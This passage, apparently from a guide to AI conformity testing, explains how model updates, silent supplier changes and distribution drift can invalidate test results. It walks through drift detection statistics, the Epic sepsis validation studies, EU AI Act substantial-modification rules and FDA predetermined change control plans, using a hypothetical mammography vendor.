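Providers choose their own version numbers and can change a product without changing its number. A test result also depends on more than the parameters.

| What to record | How a change could alter the result |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Retraining changes nearly all of them, even if nobody touches the code |
| Code | A new way of shrinking images could blur small tumours before the model receives them |
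| Thresholds and other settings | A lower alarm threshold finds more cancers but recalls more healthy women |
| Instructions given to a language model | Telling a CV sorter to prefer recent experience could push parents down the list |
| Connected databases | A chatbot that looks up drug doses gives different answers once someone edits the list |
| Hardware and operating system | Another processor may round numbers differently and tip a score that is close to the threshold |
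| Intended purpose | Software for routine screening meets different patients if doctors use it on women who have found a lump |

Digital fingerprints work well for the parameters, code and instructions, but less well for settings that customers control. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, describes a retailer's HR department that uses the vendor's interface to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the system now selects different people. The tester should therefore record the settings and the range within which customers may change them and, if the range is wide, test both ends.

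Annex VII of the AI Act requires a notified body's certificate to contain the data needed to identify the system, but doesn't list those data. A name and a version number might be legally enough, but a buyer also needs the fingerprints and the settings to check whether the certificate covers the copy on its own computers.

### When the supplier changes the model

A small company sells a CV sorter that sends each CV, with a page of instructions, to a large developer's language model over the internet. A laboratory tests the sorter on Monday. On Wednesday the developer replaces the model with a newer one under the same name and doesn't tell anyone. Every fingerprint the company can take still matches the test report, but the sorter may now rank applicants quite differently.

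Some developers offer dated versions that they promise not to change. The company should use one if it can, and the laboratory should name it in the report. This only postpones the problem, since developers eventually retire old versions. Without a fixed version, the laboratory can only report how the sorter behaved on the days of the test.

The company can at least detect a change by running the same 200 CVs through the sorter every night and counting how many decisions differ from the night before. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the company has to measure the usual variation first. If about two decisions normally change and one night 19 do, the developer has almost certainly changed something. The company still won't know whether the new decisions are better or worse, so it has to repeat the real test.

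It would be simpler for the developer to give notice. CERRE finds that the Act has few rules on how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about changes, so the company should put a notice period into its written agreement with the developer. For products certified under Annex VII, such as a tool that recognises emotions in voices, the provider must report relevant changes it plans or becomes aware of, but a provider that never checks for changes may not learn of them.

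### When the world changes

A test result can also stop being valid when the product hasn't changed, because of distribution drift. This is a change over time in the cases a system receives or in the correct answers to them. In the formula for a model's risk, *p(x)* or *p(y | x)* changes while *f* stays the same.

For example, a version of Tarnwick's software might find 84% of cancers on images from newer scanners and 70% on images from older ones. If 60% of the hospital group's cancer cases come from newer scanners, the overall sensitivity is 78.4%, which is above the required 75%. The group then takes over two hospitals with old equipment, and the share from newer scanners falls to 30%. The overall sensitivity drops to 74.2%, below the requirement, although the software has not changed.

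Schweighofer and colleagues give a limit on how much damage such a shift can do:

|err_p(f) − err_q(f)| ≤ d(p, q)

The left side is the change in the model's average error when the cases shift from *p* to *q*. The right side is the distance between the two distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). In the example, 30% of the cases have moved from one type of scanner to the other, so the distance is at most 0.3 and the error can rise by at most 30 percentage points. It actually rose by 4.2 points. A small distance is therefore reassuring, but a large one doesn't show that the error has risen much, so it is only a reason to look more closely.

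The limit also assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. Once many applicants write their letters with a chatbot, a polished letter is weaker evidence that someone writes well. A CV sorter might then receive letters much like last year's best ones but rank applicants less accurately. Monitoring only the inputs could miss this.

### Detecting drift, and the false alarms

One common way to detect drift is to compare recent inputs with the test data, one property at a time. Tarnwick could take the brightness of 1,000 images from the test and 1,000 from last month. For every level of brightness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates what share of each set is darker, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. If both sets came from the same source, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points would occur only 5% of the time. If 50% of the test images but 58% of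 last month's are darker than some level, the 8-point gap triggers an alarm.

An image has many properties besides brightness. Schweighofer and colleagues use a neural network to reduce each image to a smaller set of numbers, called features, and compare those. With 50 independent features, each tested at 5%, every check has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction tests each feature at 0.1% instead, which reduces that chance to about 5%. But a gap then has to reach almost 9 points to count, so Tarnwick would no longer notice the 8-point gap in brightness. Even with the correction, a company that checks monthly has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and one that checks daily should expect about 18 a year.

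Large samples can also trigger alarms over harmless changes. With 100,000 images in each set, a gap of less than 1 point is enough for an alarm. The drift is probably real, but it may come from something like a new hospital logo in the corner of the image. If engineers have to investigate every such alarm, they will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

Schweighofer and colleagues therefore recommend combining drift tests with a check of the model's performance on recent cases with known answers. This check is easy for parcels but hard for cancer, because it takes two years to confirm that a woman was healthy. Tarnwick can do part of the check sooner, because women with an alarm usually have further examinations within weeks. The hospitals can then calculate what share of alarms was correct. The cancers that the software missed will take much longer to appear.

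### Measured in one place and used in another

Performance often drops when a system moves to a new place, even without drift over time. Researchers check for this with external validation, which measures the system on cases from somewhere other than where its developers got their data.

A well-known example is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American company that makes hospital record systems, developed it on data from three health systems and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the program's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within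 Epic's recommended range, the program missed 67% of the sepsis cases and still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

The result is from one hospital, and a different definition of sepsis may account for part of the gap. But a hospital that had relied on Epic's figures would have expected the program to perform much better than it did.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same hospital, found an AUC of 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture were about as good as guessing. The program seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried. Its performance could therefore change if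 doctors started ordering tests earlier or later, even if the patients and the program stayed the same.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital switched the program off in April 2020 because the pandemic had also changed its patient population and the program was raising spurious alerts.

Results from the newer mammography studies are more mixed. Performance varied between devices in Blum and colleagues' Swiss data but held up in the study of five screening services. A buyer can't tell from either study how the software will perform in its own clinics. It could run its own test before relying on the software, but a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year will have only about 100 cancers to test on. If the software finds 75 of them, the margin of error is more than 8 percentage points in each direction.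 A test of that size can detect a failure as large as the one in Michigan, but not a drop from 78% to 74%.

### Substantial modification

European law deals mainly with changes to the system. Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current customer keeps using the modified system. As CERRE summarises the Act's definition, a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

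The European Commission's *Article 43* page also covers systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For other systems, the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes any change planned for in the initial assessment. Tarnwick could therefore describe a yearly retraining in its original file, with limits on what may change.

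It is less clear when an unplanned change affects compliance. The definition covers changes that do affect it, while the European Commission's *Recital 128* page also includes changes that may affect it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The difference matters because a provider often has to run the tests to find out whether compliance has suffered. Under the narrower wording, a provider could change the operating system, repeat its own tests, get the same results and conclude that it needs no new assessment. That seems reasonable if the tests are good, but it also means that the provider's own test results determine whether anyone else tests the system.

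In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on this. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and don't count, and warns against a definition so broad that companies stop improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to its series, so its preference for a narrow definition is unsurprising. But the worry is fair, because a provider that has to pay for a new assessment every time it fixes a fault may decide not to fix it.

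CERRE also discusses the opposite danger, that many small updates add up. Suppose each of ten updates lowers the sensitivity of Tarnwick's software by 0.7 points. Sensitivity would fall from 81% to 74%, but nobody would notice any single drop, because a test on 400 cancers has a margin of error of about 4 points. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments of the accumulated changes. Providers can also compare each new version with the one that passed the assessment, as well as with the previous one.

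### Who decides about a change

Under point 4.7 of Annex VII, a provider with a notified body's certificate must report any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. If the makers of the emotion-recognition program retrained it on more older faces, the body might ask for new results by age group and issue a supplement. If they wanted to sell it to employers for job interviews, the body should insist on a new assessment, since the purpose, the people and the harm from mistakes would all be different. (The AI Act in fact bans most emotion recognition at work, so the assessment would be short.)

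Under internal control, the provider of a CV sorter decides whether its own update is substantial and, if so, assesses the system again itself.

Tarnwick's software follows the route for regulated products, where point 4.7 doesn't apply. Article 43(4) still applies, and medical device law has its own rules on reporting changes.

Drift doesn't trigger any of these procedures, because the system has not changed. Point 5.3 of Annex VII comes closest to addressing drift. It lets notified bodies run tests during periodic audits. A notified body could use such an audit to test the emotion program on faces from the past year, but it doesn't have to run any tests, and Annex VII sets no interval for the audits.

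The wording also causes a problem for Tarnwick. Point 5 now covers regulated products too, but point 5.3 allows tests of systems with a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", and Tarnwick's certificate was issued under medical device law instead. It would be sensible to treat the two certificates as equivalent, since lawmakers had little reason to extend the surveillance rules to these products and leave out the tests. A manufacturer that didn't want to be tested could still dispute that they are equivalent.

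The provider has to monitor its system after sale in every case. The European Union's 2026 amendments replaced a planned binding template for this monitoring with guidance that includes a voluntary one. The Commission has to publish the guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The template would be more useful if it included a performance check on recent cases and a limit at which the provider has to act.

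### Old designs that never expire

Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Any test result for such a system may be years old.

The exemption refers to "significant changes in their designs", while Article 43(4) refers to "substantial modification", and it is unclear whether the two mean the same thing. Retraining is the difficult case. Tarnwick could replace every parameter while keeping the architecture, code and purpose. An engineer might say the design is the same, but a tester would have to start again. If retraining doesn't count as a design change, a provider can replace the whole learned part of its product and stay exempt. But counting it would give a provider a reason not to retrain software that is getting worse because of drift.

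The second reading fits the purpose of the Act better, because a test result does not carry over to new parameters. The bad incentive it creates would be weaker if authorities checked how well old systems still work. For systems meant for public authorities, the problem ends with their 2030 deadline.

### The American plan for future changes

The United States lets makers of medical devices get approval for some changes before they make them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out how this works for software functions that use AI. A maker with an authorised plan can release the updates the plan covers without a new marketing application for each, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists the plan's three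 parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact.

If Tarnwick wanted to sell in the United States and add a new make of scanner later, its plan might look like this:

- *Modification:* Tarnwick will retrain the model so that it also accepts images from the new scanner. The users, the patients and the purpose stay the same.
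- *Method:* Tarnwick will collect 200 cancers and 750 healthy women examined on the new scanner, none of whom appear in the training data. The software must find at least 161 of the 200 cancers, which would show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 75%. It must also pass the original test again, on 400 new cancers from the old scanners, by finding at least 315. The plan sets similar limits for false alarms.
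- *Impact:* Retraining could make the software worse on the old scanners. The repeated test is there to detect this, and Tarnwick will keep the old version running if the new one fails.

A year later Tarnwick retrains the model. The new version finds 166 of the 200 cancers on the new scanner and 321 of the 400 on the old ones, and it also meets the limits for false alarms, so Tarnwick can release the update and change the instructions for use. If the new version had found only 309 cancers on the old scanners, Tarnwick could not have released it under the plan, however well it did on the new one. Tarnwick would need to submit a new application if it wanted the software to clear some women without a radiologist, because the plan does not cover that use.

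The European rule on planned changes could work in much the same way. The main difference is who approves the plan. In the United States, the FDA reviews the plan before the maker may use it. In Europe, a notified body would see the plan for a biometric system or a medical device in the technical documentation, but the provider of a CV sorter writes and approves its own plan. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider could write that it will "retrain the model to improve accuracy" and claim that this covers almost any later version. Assessors should accept a plan only if it contains test cases, limits and a rule for what happens after a failure, as Tarnwick's does.

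### How much to test again

Repeating every test after every change is the safest policy, but Tarnwick wouldn't have enough cancer cases to do it. One full test uses 400 cases, about as many as the hospital group sees in a year, and six releases a year would require 2,400.

The Blue Guide, the European Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests for aspects that a modification leaves unaffected, as CERRE explains. This works well for a machine with separate parts, such as a forklift, where a new seat doesn't affect the brakes.

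The parts of a learned model are much harder to separate. When developers train a network on new data, it can lose some of what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Tarnwick might retrain its model on images from newer scanners and raise sensitivity on those scanners from 76% to 85%, while sensitivity on older scanners falls from 80% to 71%. If it tested the model only on images from newer scanners, it would report the improvement and miss the decline.

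A system can fail in a similar way when another system that supplies its input changes. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before an operation, and another uses that estimate to set its alarm limits on the ward. The maker of the first program improves it, and it now rates some patients as low risk instead of high. The second program then monitors them less closely and may miss patients it would have caught before, although nobody has changed it. Each program could still pass its own test, so somebody has to test the two together, and the hospital may be the only one able to.

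The amount of retesting can still depend on the change. If Tarnwick only redesigns its screens and the model's fingerprint is the same, the measured sensitivity of the software alone still holds, though doctors may read the new screens differently. If Tarnwick moves the alarm threshold, it can recalculate sensitivity and specificity from the stored scores without running the model again, provided it didn't use those cases to choose the new threshold.

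A hardware change requires comparing the system's outputs on the old and new computers, which can be done without knowing the right answers. Tarnwick runs the same 2,995 randomly chosen examinations on both. If every decision is the same, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of decisions differ. Among 40,000 women, that limit still allows different decisions for up to 40, and if all 40 had cancer, they would be a tenth of the group's cancers. Tarnwick should therefore compare a large number of cancer images separately.

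After retraining, a similar comparison can save a lot of work. Suppose the old and new versions disagree about 600 of the 40,000 women. Only those 600 diagnoses affect which version finds more cancers, because the versions give everyone else the same result. If 30 of the 600 women have cancer, and the new version flagged 21 of them and the old one 9, the new version finds 12 more cancers. A difference this large in its favour would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the versions were equally good. The comparison can't reveal cancers that both versions miss, so it doesn't replace the full test. But Tarnwick could use it for small updates and repeat the full test once a year, or sooner if the versions disagree more than expected.

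### Where the quality management system comes in

None of this works unless somebody at Tarnwick keeps track of the changes, because the laboratory isn't there when an engineer adjusts how the software shrinks images. A quality management system should require the engineer to record the change and someone else to decide which tests to repeat, and it should block the release until the software has passed them. It should also keep a list of which version runs in which hospital and name the person who has to respond to a drift alarm.

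An audit of these procedures is weak evidence that the software finds enough cancers, but much better evidence that the software in use today is the version the laboratory tested. A company without such procedures could pass an excellent product test in March and not know in June whether the result still applies.

To check whether hospitals are running the version that was tested, auditors could pick five and compare the software's fingerprint and settings at each with the test report. If one hospital runs a different version, they can ask for the record of the change and the results of the repeated tests. A notified body with the power to test could also run the installed copy on a few hundred recent images from that hospital, which might also reveal whether the patients or the scanners had changed.
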